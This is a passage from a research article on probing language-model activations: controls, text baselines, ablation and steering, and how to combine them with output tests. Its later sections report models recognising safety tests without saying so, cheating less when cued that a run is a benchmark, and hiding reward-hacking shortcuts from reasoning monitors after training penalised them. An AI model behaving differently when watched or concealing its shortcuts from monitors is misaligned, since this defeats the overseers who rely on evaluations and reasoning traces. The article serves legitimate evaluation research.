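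A flexible probe can memorise its training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their probes read the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model, and assigned each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "cat" might have tag 17 wherever it appeared. Grammar does not help with these tags, so the probe has to memorise which tag goes with which word. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

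selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

A linear probe and a neural network probe predict real part-of-speech tags from ELMo equally well. But the neural network learns random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. This is one reason to prefer linear probes.

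Selectivity is an imperfect measure, however. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on a random task comes only from the probe. If hidden states make it easy to tell which word is present, they help with random tags too. In Hewitt and Liang's own results, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded with the help of the hidden states. A probe that needs a lot of capacity or training data scores worse.

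Control tasks of this kind need inputs that recur, as single words do. Whole questions rarely recur, so researchers often shuffle the training labels instead. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) did this for a probe that assigns descriptions to one of ten emotions, and accuracy fell to 10.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. This result rules out some faults in the scoring, but it does not show whether the probe needed the model's representations, because the real labels may be easy to predict from the text of the descriptions alone.

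### Labels that the text gives away

To check this, researchers train a second classifier on the text alone. In the emotion study, a classifier based on weighted word counts got 54.6% right, and the best probe got 63.6%. The probe beat guessing by almost 54 points but beat the word-count classifier by only 9. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a text classifier and a constant guess of the most common label.

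A model computes its hidden states from the text, so anyone with the text and a copy of the model could in principle recover everything in them. The baseline measures how much a simple classifier can recover from the text alone. If a probe does better, the model has probably helped to extract the information.

How much activation-based methods outperform text-based ones depends on the property. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a method based on activations detected positive and negative sentiment with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.83 for word counts, which handle phrases like "not bad" poorly. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes were better than text classifiers overall at identifying kinds of reasoning step, but not at identifying steps that break a problem into parts, because models introduce those with stock phrases.

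Text baselines matter a great deal for one result about unanswerable questions. The experiment gave Llama-3.1-8B the 3,369 questions in the SelfAware dataset, 1,031 of which have no known answer, for instance because they are philosophical or ask about the future. A probe distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each kind) of 97.4%, but the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones. The author interpreted this as a gap between what the model represents and what it does.

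The first figure is less impressive because the dataset's answerable questions come from existing quiz collections and its unanswerable ones from elsewhere, so they differ in wording and subject. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that a classifier using only the words of the question reached an AUC of 0.87 on SelfAware, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for probes. The probes do seem to detect something more general, since a SelfAware probe on Gemma-2-2B had an AUC of 0.76 on a very different test, which mixed questions about real and invented countries, and a probe trained on the country questions had 0.64 on SelfAware. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) likewise found that directions from reading-comprehension datasets carried over to SelfAware, though they worked well only after the researchers reset the threshold.

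A model can recognise an unanswerable question without self-knowledge. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) describes this task as mainly reading comprehension, since whether a question is philosophical doesn't depend on what the reader knows.

The published counts show that the model declined 27.4% of answerable questions (641 of 2,337), slightly more than the 24.4% of unanswerable ones, so its refusals did not track answerability. It may have declined trivia it could not recall while engaging with speculative questions, which is often what a user would want. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, judged which replies were refusals, and the author checked 15 of its judgements by hand.

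Among the unanswerable questions, the ones the model answered lay slightly further towards the "unanswerable" end of the decoded direction than the ones it declined. We would expect the opposite if the direction normally triggered a refusal. But the experiment didn't change the activations, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the direction for anything.

### Signals that belong to the question

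A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly may only have learned which questions are hard. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* by training one probe on the target model's hidden states and others on the hidden states of different models. Each probe predicted whether the target would answer correctly, using states recorded at the last token of the question, before any answer. If the target's states contain private information about whether it will be right, the probe trained on them should be more accurate than the others.

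The table gives the AUC of the model's own probe minus that of the best outside probe. The ranges cover three datasets of factual questions and two of maths problems.

| Target model | Facts, all questions | Facts, models disagree | Maths, all questions | Maths, models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.017 to +0.021 | +0.023 to +0.034 | −0.025 to −0.006 | −0.035 to −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.012 to +0.002 | +0.018 to +0.032 | −0.014 to −0.005 | −0.011 to +0.012 |
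| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 to −0.005 | +0.015 to +0.016 | −0.011 to 0.000 | −0.060 to −0.004 |

On the full datasets, only Gemma's own states helped. They were also usually the best outside predictor of the other models' answers, so they may just be more informative about questions in general.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a difference. Two models are both right or both wrong on around 80% of factual questions, so a sign that one will succeed is also a good sign for the other. They therefore looked separately at the questions that only one model got right. On these questions, a model's own states had a small advantage in all three factual datasets. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew with depth, as one would expect if it reflected the model's retrieval of a fact. In maths, they found no consistent advantage at any depth.

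This is good evidence that the target model has some private information about its factual recall, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Using only cases where the models disagree handicaps the outside probe, because any sign in the outside model's states that it will succeed is then misleading about the target. The advantage of probing the target's own states was also less consistent on Mintaka, one of the factual datasets, when the researchers added the larger Qwen3-32B to the comparison.

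Similar doubts apply to claims that models can introspect. In some experiments, researchers derive labels from a model's activations and then show the model examples until it can predict the labels. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that classifiers with access only to the input predicted the labels as well as the model did, so success at such a task does not show that the model is consulting its internal states.

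### Recall is not the same as truth

Even if a probe detects something specific to the model, it could be something that merely tends to accompany right answers. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it learned about the subject, regardless of whether the resulting answer is true.

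Researchers gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model might wrongly continue with "Chicago" because its training text links Obama with that city. For a person it knows little about, it might guess "Portland". To separate these two kinds of error, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. An error counted as associated, like "Chicago", if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and otherwise as unassociated, like "Portland".

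The table shows how well three signals separated each kind of error from correct answers, as AUCs.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

Associated errors produce probe results and model outputs very similar to those for correct answers. A probe tested on a mixture of errors can therefore get a respectable score mostly by detecting whether the model recalled anything. Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's mistakes overall, but about 29% on the most popular subjects, which people probably ask about most.

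Cheang and colleagues also tried to train Llama to decline questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new unassociated errors but only 28% of associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined among questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it still declined only 33% of new ones.

Some of the overlap follows from the definition of associated errors, which picks out errors that depend on the subject's name as strongly as correct answers do. The researchers acknowledge this for their attention results. But they also found the similarity when they disrupted other parts of the computation, which the definition does not guarantee. The best probes had AUCs of 0.69 and 0.63 on associated errors, so the hidden states carry a little information about truth beyond recall, but far too little for a dependable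 lie detector.

### Does a better probe mean that the model is lying?

When a probe is more accurate than a model's answers, it is tempting to conclude that the model knows the truth and hides it. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this idea on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared each model's probabilities for the possible answers with a linear probe on its final hidden state. These are the accuracies for GPT-J, in per cent:

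| Dataset | Model's answer | Probe | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

If hidden knowledge explained the probe's lead, the probe should be confidently right and the model confidently wrong on many questions. Liu and colleagues label these cases "deception", in quotation marks because deceiving someone also involves a view of what the other person believes. They found a significant number only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors.

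In most disagreements between the model and the probe, one of them had low confidence. Sometimes the model gave a wrong answer with high confidence while the probe had low confidence, which the researchers call confabulation. In other cases, the model and the probe did well on different questions, so averaging their predictions gave the best results.

The probes were also better calibrated. When a probe gave an answer a probability of 70%, it was right about 70% of the time. In a talk on *Cognitive Dissonance*, Stephen Casper attributed this to an unequal comparison, since the probe learns from many labelled examples while the model answers without any. When the team fine-tuned GPT2-XL on true answers, the fine-tuned model's answers beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe still led by 1.7 points on BoolQ.

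On CREAK, the models' accuracy was close to 50%. A misplaced threshold could explain this too, but the paper does not report the AUC for the models' answers, which would settle the question. Liu and colleagues expect that a better prompt would change the CREAK results substantially. Their findings show that a probe's higher accuracy is not enough to establish deception, but they come from two models that are now very old, so they do not rule out deception in current models.

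### Removing, adding and replacing information

Researchers have three common ways of changing decodable information to test whether a model uses it, and these answer different questions.

Ablation removes the information and checks whether the model does worse. The simplest version takes the probe's direction ŵ, scaled to length 1, and subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

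*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither a large drop in accuracy after ablation nor the absence of one establishes whether the model needs the information a probe decodes, because a new probe trained on the altered states usually recovers that information in full. For example, suppose a hidden state stores the same value y twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads only the first copy. Ablation then leaves (0, y). The model's accuracy falls if it uses the first copy but not if it uses the second, and y is still in the state in both cases.

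Jiang therefore removed one direction after another, training a new probe each time, until probes did no better than chance or the number of removals reached a limit. The tests used small networks trained to track a running state, such as whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. On two such tasks, removing a single direction reduced the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set eliminated 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of network and task, compared with at most 4% for an equally large random set. Removing only one direction had made information that the networks depended on look irrelevant.

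In steering, researchers add a direction to the model's hidden state and check whether the output changes as expected, as in the experiments on the user's role. If it does, and random directions don't have the same effect, then the direction can influence the output, but the model may not ordinarily rely on it. Jiang cites a 2024 finding by Makelov and colleagues that changing part of a hidden state can affect the output through a pathway that is normally dormant.

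Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with a state from another. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had models solve a problem step by step and saved the hidden states. They then asked for an immediate answer and substituted one saved state at the last position of the prompt. On average, 17% of the saved states corrected the answer in Llama-3.1-8B and 28% in Qwen2.5-7B. A successful patch shows that the saved state was enough to correct the answer, but it does not show which of the many things in that state mattered.

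### A triage model that misses emergencies

The best-known failure of such interventions is from medicine. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave models 400 patient messages and case descriptions, including 144 that physicians had judged hazardous. Qwen2.5-7B flagged 65 of the 144, or 45%. A probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. The researchers subtracted the 45% from the AUC and reported a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and behaviour.

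But an AUC and a detection rate are different quantities. Measured by accuracy, the probe was right in 96% of cases and the model in 70%. The detection rate also depended on a keyword list that often missed the model's advice to staff to contact the patient's doctor. A better list raised the rate from 45% to 73%.

The larger problem is that the probe may have learned to recognise where the cases came from. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. Someone who knew no medicine and called every physician-written case hazardous would be right 80% of the time, which is better than the model. The probe already had an AUC of 0.964 at the earliest layer, where the hidden states probably carry little more than which words the input contains, because the researchers averaged them over the whole input. Basu and colleagues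 do not report a text-only baseline or separate probe results for each source, so we can't tell how much of the 0.982 reflects medical knowledge.

They then tried to correct the missed hazards in Qwen and Steerling-8B. Steerling-8B's computation passes through thousands of labelled medical concepts that researchers can switch on or off.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
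|---|---|---|
| Steerling: suppress hazard-related concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: suppress random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: amplify 20 hazard-related features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: add a correction vector at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: add a correction vector at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Even the best result, in the last row, leaves three quarters of the missed hazards uncorrected. It may also be too favourable, because the researchers tested the vector on the same cases they used to compute it and do not report its effect on harmless cases. A vector that made the model recommend urgent care for everyone would also have corrected missed hazards. They had no time to test a random vector at the same strength, but at half that strength their vector clearly did better than a random one.

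So none of these methods is a usable repair. The experiment is much weaker as evidence about whether Qwen uses its information about hazards. The correction vector is the average difference between hazards the model caught and hazards it missed, and it only partly matches the direction that separates hazardous from harmless cases (a cosine similarity of 0.50, where 1 means the same direction), so the intervention did not directly test the information the probe found. The feature test changed no verdicts, even with random features. Later layers may have compensated, as the researchers suggest, or the change may have been too small to matter.

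### What can be said for probing

If a probe result fails one of these controls, it no longer supports the claim, but the claim may still be true. If another model's hidden states predict a fact equally well, both models may have learned it. The comparison by Ashuach and colleagues counts against the claim that models have special self-knowledge about maths problems, but not against the claim that their hidden states contain mathematical information.

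Several earlier results also hold up against the most relevant controls. On Choo and colleagues' misleading requests, the probes still outperformed text classifiers by roughly 20 points. Gekhman and colleagues had their probe rank different answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty can't explain its success, and their choice of training questions makes it less likely that the probe only detects missing knowledge. It could still rank a wrong answer too highly because that answer is associated with the question, and a probe on another model's states would show how much of the ranking is specific to the model. Ravulapalli and Chadha's pushes in the decoded direction corrected far more errors than random pushes did, so the decoded information can at least affect the output.

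An intervention can fail for many reasons, so a failure is hard to interpret. The information may exist in several copies, as in Jiang's example, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer. When Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M to track how deeply brackets were nested, the probe's performance had reached its ceiling by layer 11, but ablating the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7.

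Another possibility is that no single direction works for every question. Mehrafarin and Konstas built a separate direction for each question from saved states that had produced the right answer and saved states that had not. Turning the last hidden state of the prompt towards that direction raised Llama's average accuracy on 25 tasks from 46% to 85%. When they instead used each task's average direction, accuracy stayed at 46%. A researcher who tried only the average might conclude that nothing in the hidden states could be used.

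This result shows that steering with one average vector, as Basu and colleagues did, can miss changes that would have worked. It does not mean that the model already had the right answer when it replied immediately, because the directions come from step-by-step solutions and the researchers needed the correct answers to select the states.

To show that a model does not use some information, a researcher would have to remove the information until new probes could no longer find it, and then show that the model performs as well as before. Jiang's experiments contain one such case, in one of four training runs of a small network on the odd-or-even task. After Jiang removed 23 directions from the network's last layer, a new probe was right 51.4% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and the network still solved the task. Either the network did not need the information at that layer, or it stored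 the information in a form that no linear probe can read.

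## How should output tests and activation probes be combined?

When an output test and a probe disagree, another test can usually narrow down the reason. The table lists possible patterns of results when researchers check whether a model has an ability or piece of information. For each pattern, it gives the strongest conclusion the results allow and a sensible next test.

"Yes" means the test found the ability or information across enough questions to rule out luck, and "no" means it did not. A dash means the conclusion does not depend on that test. Entries in the probe column apply only if the researchers have used the usual controls, such as a text classifier. An intervention counts as a "yes" only if it changed the output as predicted and random changes of the same size did not.

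| Default text | Varied prompts and samples | Token probabilities | Controlled probe | Intervention | Strongest conclusion | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | – | – | – | – | The model does this by default, in conditions like those of the test | Repeat the test in conditions closer to real use |
| No | Yes | – | – | – | The model can express it but does not do so by default | Check that the new prompt did not supply the answer |
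| No | – | Yes | No better than the token probabilities | – | The information reaches the output scores but not the answers | Fit a new threshold on separate questions |
| No | No | Weaker than the probe | Yes | – | The hidden states contain information that these readings of the output miss | Try more readings of the output, then intervene |
| No | No | Weaker than the probe | Yes | No | The information is decodable, but nothing shows that the model uses it | Intervene at other layers and remove every copy |
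| No | No | Weaker than the probe | Yes | Yes | The information can affect the output | Remove it and see whether the model does worse |
| No | No | No | No | – | None of these tests found anything | Check that the tests work on a model known to have the ability, then fine-tune briefly |
| Yes | – | – | No | – | The probe missed information that the model has | Try another layer, token or kind of probe |

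Results often fall between two rows of the table. On the logic questions, most of what a probe found in Qwen3-0.6B was already in the model's logit margin, but some was not. Villuri and colleagues also checked whether wording could explain the probe's AUC of 0.964. A baseline that used only word overlap reached 0.759, and a separate text encoder reached 0.642. The probe still reached 0.897 on 73 false conclusions built from almost exactly the same words as the true ones, so it detects more than wording.

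The same researchers found a much less favourable result for a more common design, in which the model writes its answer freely and a probe predicts whether the answer is right. On new material, ten visible features of the answer text predicted this at least as well as the hidden states did. Labelling answers right or wrong by a rough rule also created a signal that probes could learn and that carried over to new material. Anyone who uses this design should check the labels and the answer text before looking for hidden knowledge.

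### Matching the tests to the claim

A hospital choosing a triage model needs to know how many emergencies the model will flag in messages like those its patients send, and only an output test measures that. Even if a probe has an AUC of 0.98, the model may still dismiss a patient's emergency. The hospital could build the probe into its system, but it would then need to run an output test on the combined system.

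An output test predicts real behaviour only if the test conditions are similar enough to real use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reproduced some cybersecurity incidents in a simulated environment. Two models took harmful actions there much less often than Claude Mythos 5 had, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because the models were right, Anthropic was cautious about applying the results to the real world.

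A claim that a model lacks an ability needs both elicitation and internal evidence, because the two tend to fail for different reasons. An awkward prompt can stop a model from writing something that a probe could still decode. A linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, which the model may still write. Suppose that when a model has an ability, elicitation misses it 40% of the time and probes miss it 30% of the time. If these errors are independent, both methods miss it only 12% of the time, so a double failure is about eight times as likely from a model without the ability as from one with it. For either failure alone, the ratio is about three. Real errors will overlap to some extent, so the gain from using both methods will be smaller.

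A claim that a model conceals information needs the strongest evidence, because the probe must recover that information better than any method that uses the output. Researchers can't try every such method, but a serious attempt would include repeated samples, the logit margin, another answer format and a direct question about the information. The probe and the output methods should also get similar help, unlike in the study of what requests require, where the probes had far more labelled examples. Even a probe that outperforms all these methods does not show that the model intends to hide anything.

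### Does the model suspect a test?

Developers now use both kinds of evidence to check whether a model has recognised a safety test without saying so. Such a model may behave better in the test than it would in real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a limited set of partners in April, reports a search for this unspoken recognition.

The main tool was an activation verbaliser, which describes a hidden state in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how to train one. A copy of the language model writes a description z of a hidden state h. A second copy, R, tries to reconstruct h from the description alone. Training reduces the average reconstruction error:

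L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructions recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the hidden states. However, training does not directly reward true descriptions, and many of the descriptions contain false details about the text the model has read. The researchers therefore trust general themes more than specific details, especially themes that recur across neighbouring tokens.

Anthropic applied the verbaliser to Mythos Preview at the token just before each reply, in invented scenarios that did not mention testing. It found no sign that the model suspected a test in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and suspicion in 7.6%. The model mostly did not mention this suspicion in its replies. In one scenario, it refused to help buy enriched uranium, citing the risk of nuclear proliferation, while the verbaliser's output included the phrase "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".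 As a control, Anthropic checked about 2,700 turns from its staff's coding work and found suspicion in seven (0.3%).

A linear probe for the same property was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. At least one of the two must therefore measure suspicion poorly, so the 7.6% is only a rough indication.

The interventions provide stronger evidence. In an early version of the model, Anthropic suppressed three directions related to being tested or monitored. For comparison, it also suppressed directions derived from ordinary contrasts, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Suppressing the test-related directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model, while suppressing the ordinary directions had smaller effects or no significant effect. Even then, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude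 models did without any intervention. These representations therefore affect behaviour in tests, and the model's ordinary test scores probably make it look somewhat better behaved than it is. The size of this bias is unclear, because the effect depends on how strongly the researchers suppress the directions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the verbaliser more thoroughly on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the verbaliser's descriptions indicated that the model was aware of a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Steering the model towards or away from test awareness changed the share of flagged transcripts as expected, and making the prompts more realistic never raised it.

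False alarms alone could produce a rate close to the 5% line, though. If one description in a thousand were a false alarm, independently of the others, the 50-token rule would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 0.049). In practice, the researchers flagged 2 of 50 real coding transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations.

On an evaluation of whether a model will resort to blackmail, Opus 4.6 wrote about being tested more often than the verbaliser detected it. The 50 sampled tokens usually missed the short passage where the model raised the subject, and the verbaliser found no sign of it even in the tokens next to that passage. A negative result from the verbaliser is therefore weak evidence that a model does not suspect it is being tested.

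These studies compare the verbaliser's output with what the model happened to write, so they show unspoken awareness but not concealment in the strict sense. They lack a comparison with the model's answer to a direct question, such as whether the preceding conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for preferring the verbaliser. A question might prompt the model to work out something it had not noticed earlier, and a deceptive model might lie. These are good reasons to expect the two methods to give different results, but running both would show how much the results differ. Researchers should also ask the question after real conversations, in case the model always answers yes.

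Newer models show more signs of test awareness. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge concluded that internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three slightly older models. These are shares of transcripts, so they are not comparable with the 7.6% figure, which is a share of turns. cheema objects that the system card gives almost no information about whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

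An output test can measure how a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour, while internal readings can only help to detect that belief. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, in an environment that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single environment. Developers could use internal readings to find the tests that models recognise, then run those tests with and without obvious cues that they are tests.

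### When training makes the writing less informative

Many developers also monitor a model's written reasoning. This works only while the model writes about what it is doing, and training can change that. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from its production models, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses this case to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

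*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's figures. Over the run, openly discussed shortcuts appeared to fall by 61%, based on how often the reasoning contained words associated with them, but features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

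The 61% figure counts words, and it exaggerates how much open discussion declined. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The number taken silently rose from about 11 to 46, while the number the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

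Google could detect the problem because it could examine the solutions. Where that is difficult, a probe for shortcuts might serve as a second check, but only if developers keep it out of training. Rewarding a model for a low probe score could lead it to change the hidden states the probe reads while still taking shortcuts.

### A proposed study of user turns

Nobody has yet combined these methods to find out whether chat models anticipate users. The proposal below starts with Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-120b, two of the models that Shekkizhar and colleagues tested. Under sampling, Qwen3.5-27B often reacted to complete GSM8K answers, while gpt-oss-120b hardly ever did.

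The study needs people to ask these models questions, read the answers and reply. Many of the conversations should be about school maths, where the follow-up rates were lowest. Collecting new conversations would ensure that the models had not trained on them. The researchers should also ask other people to pick out the real reply from two candidates. If people can't do this, we would learn very little from a model's failure.

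**Step 1: probabilities.** The researchers compare the probability that a model gives to a user's real reply with the probability it gives to a reply from another conversation. They use replies to different answers to the same question, so that the topic does not give the real one away. Some replies, such as "thanks", are likely after almost anything, so the score should measure how much the answer matters:

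gain(u) = log p(u | q, a) − log p(u | q, a′)

Here q is the question, a is the answer the user saw, a′ is a different answer to the same question, and u is a candidate reply. Suppose the user asks for a 350-word poem, and a is too short while a′ is too long. The real reply, "Can you make it longer?", might have a log probability of −12 after the short poem and −15 after the long one. Its gain is 3, so it is about 20 times as likely after the short poem. "Can you make it shorter?" might have log probabilities of −14 and −12, a gain of −2. The model would get this pair right.

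Guessing would get half the pairs right, and with 1,000 independent pairs the margin of error is about three percentage points. A score well above 50% would show that the model's probabilities reflect how users react to particular answers, even if the model copies the question whenever it generates text. A score near 50% would leave open whether the hidden states contain a forecast that does not affect the model's predictions of the user turn.

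In step 2, the researchers label each real reply by type, such as an objection, a request for more detail, a request for changes, or a new topic. They train a linear probe to predict the type from the hidden state at the last token of the assistant's answer, before any user header. The baseline is the same kind of classifier trained on a text embedding, a vector that a separate model computes from the question and answer. Both classifiers train on the same conversations, and the test conversations come from other users and topics.

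If the probe does no better than the embedding, its success may reflect only that some questions attract more objections than others. If it does better, the model's hidden states contain information about how the user will respond that the embedding does not. The researchers should then ask the model, in an ordinary assistant turn, which type of reply to expect, and compare its scores for the possible answers with the probe's. The results would suggest concealment only if the probe also outperforms both those scores and the probabilities from the first step.

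The third step is to intervene on the model's hidden states. Suppose the probe finds a direction that predicts objections. Adding it to the hidden states at the end of the answer should make the generated user turn more likely to object. The objection should also concern something in the answer, since a direction that only makes the text more negative would produce complaints too. The researchers would compare the effect with those of random directions and of the user role vector that Jeong and colleagues found, which makes messages more like a user's in general. They should try several strengths because, at the highest strength that Jeong and colleagues used, Qwen3.5-9B predicted that about 15% of users would leave after the first turn, although all of them stayed for eight turns.

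Changing the user turn by adding the direction would show that the direction can affect that turn, but not that the model normally relies on it. To test that, the researchers would remove the information until new probes could no longer find it, then repeat the first step. If the model became worse at picking out real replies but predicted other text about as well as before, it probably relies on the information. If neither adding nor removing the direction had any effect, the information would be decodable, but there would be no evidence that the model uses it to write as the user.

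In step 4, the researchers briefly fine-tune copies of the model on 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 real user replies, counting only the user's tokens towards the training error. The examples come from subjects such as cooking and travel, and the test uses maths. If 30 examples are enough to make the model react sensibly to maths answers, it probably had most of the ability already, but if it needs thousands, training may have taught it the ability.

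How many training examples count as few depends on how fast the model learns in general. For comparison, researchers can train other copies on replies that follow an invented rule the model can't have learned before, such as complaining whenever an answer starts with a vowel. If the model learns real reactions much faster than this rule, it already knew something about them. Researchers could also train copies on real replies shuffled between conversations, so that none fits the answer before it. If these copies also began to react sensibly, the training must mainly have stopped them from copying the question, because the examples contained no sensible reactions to learn from.

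A model would very probably not anticipate users' reactions in conversations of this kind if it failed several tests that people and UserLM-8b, the model trained to write as a user, did not. People and UserLM-8b would both need to pick out the real replies. A probe on UserLM-8b would also need to beat the text embedding, to show that the method works. The tested model would need to pick out real replies no better than chance, even with clear instructions to answer as the user. Its hidden states would also have to add nothing to the embedding, and it would have to learn real reactions no faster than the invented rule.

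That outcome is unlikely for Qwen3.5-27B, given its sampled follow-ups on GSM8K. For gpt-oss-120b on the same problems, it remains a real possibility.
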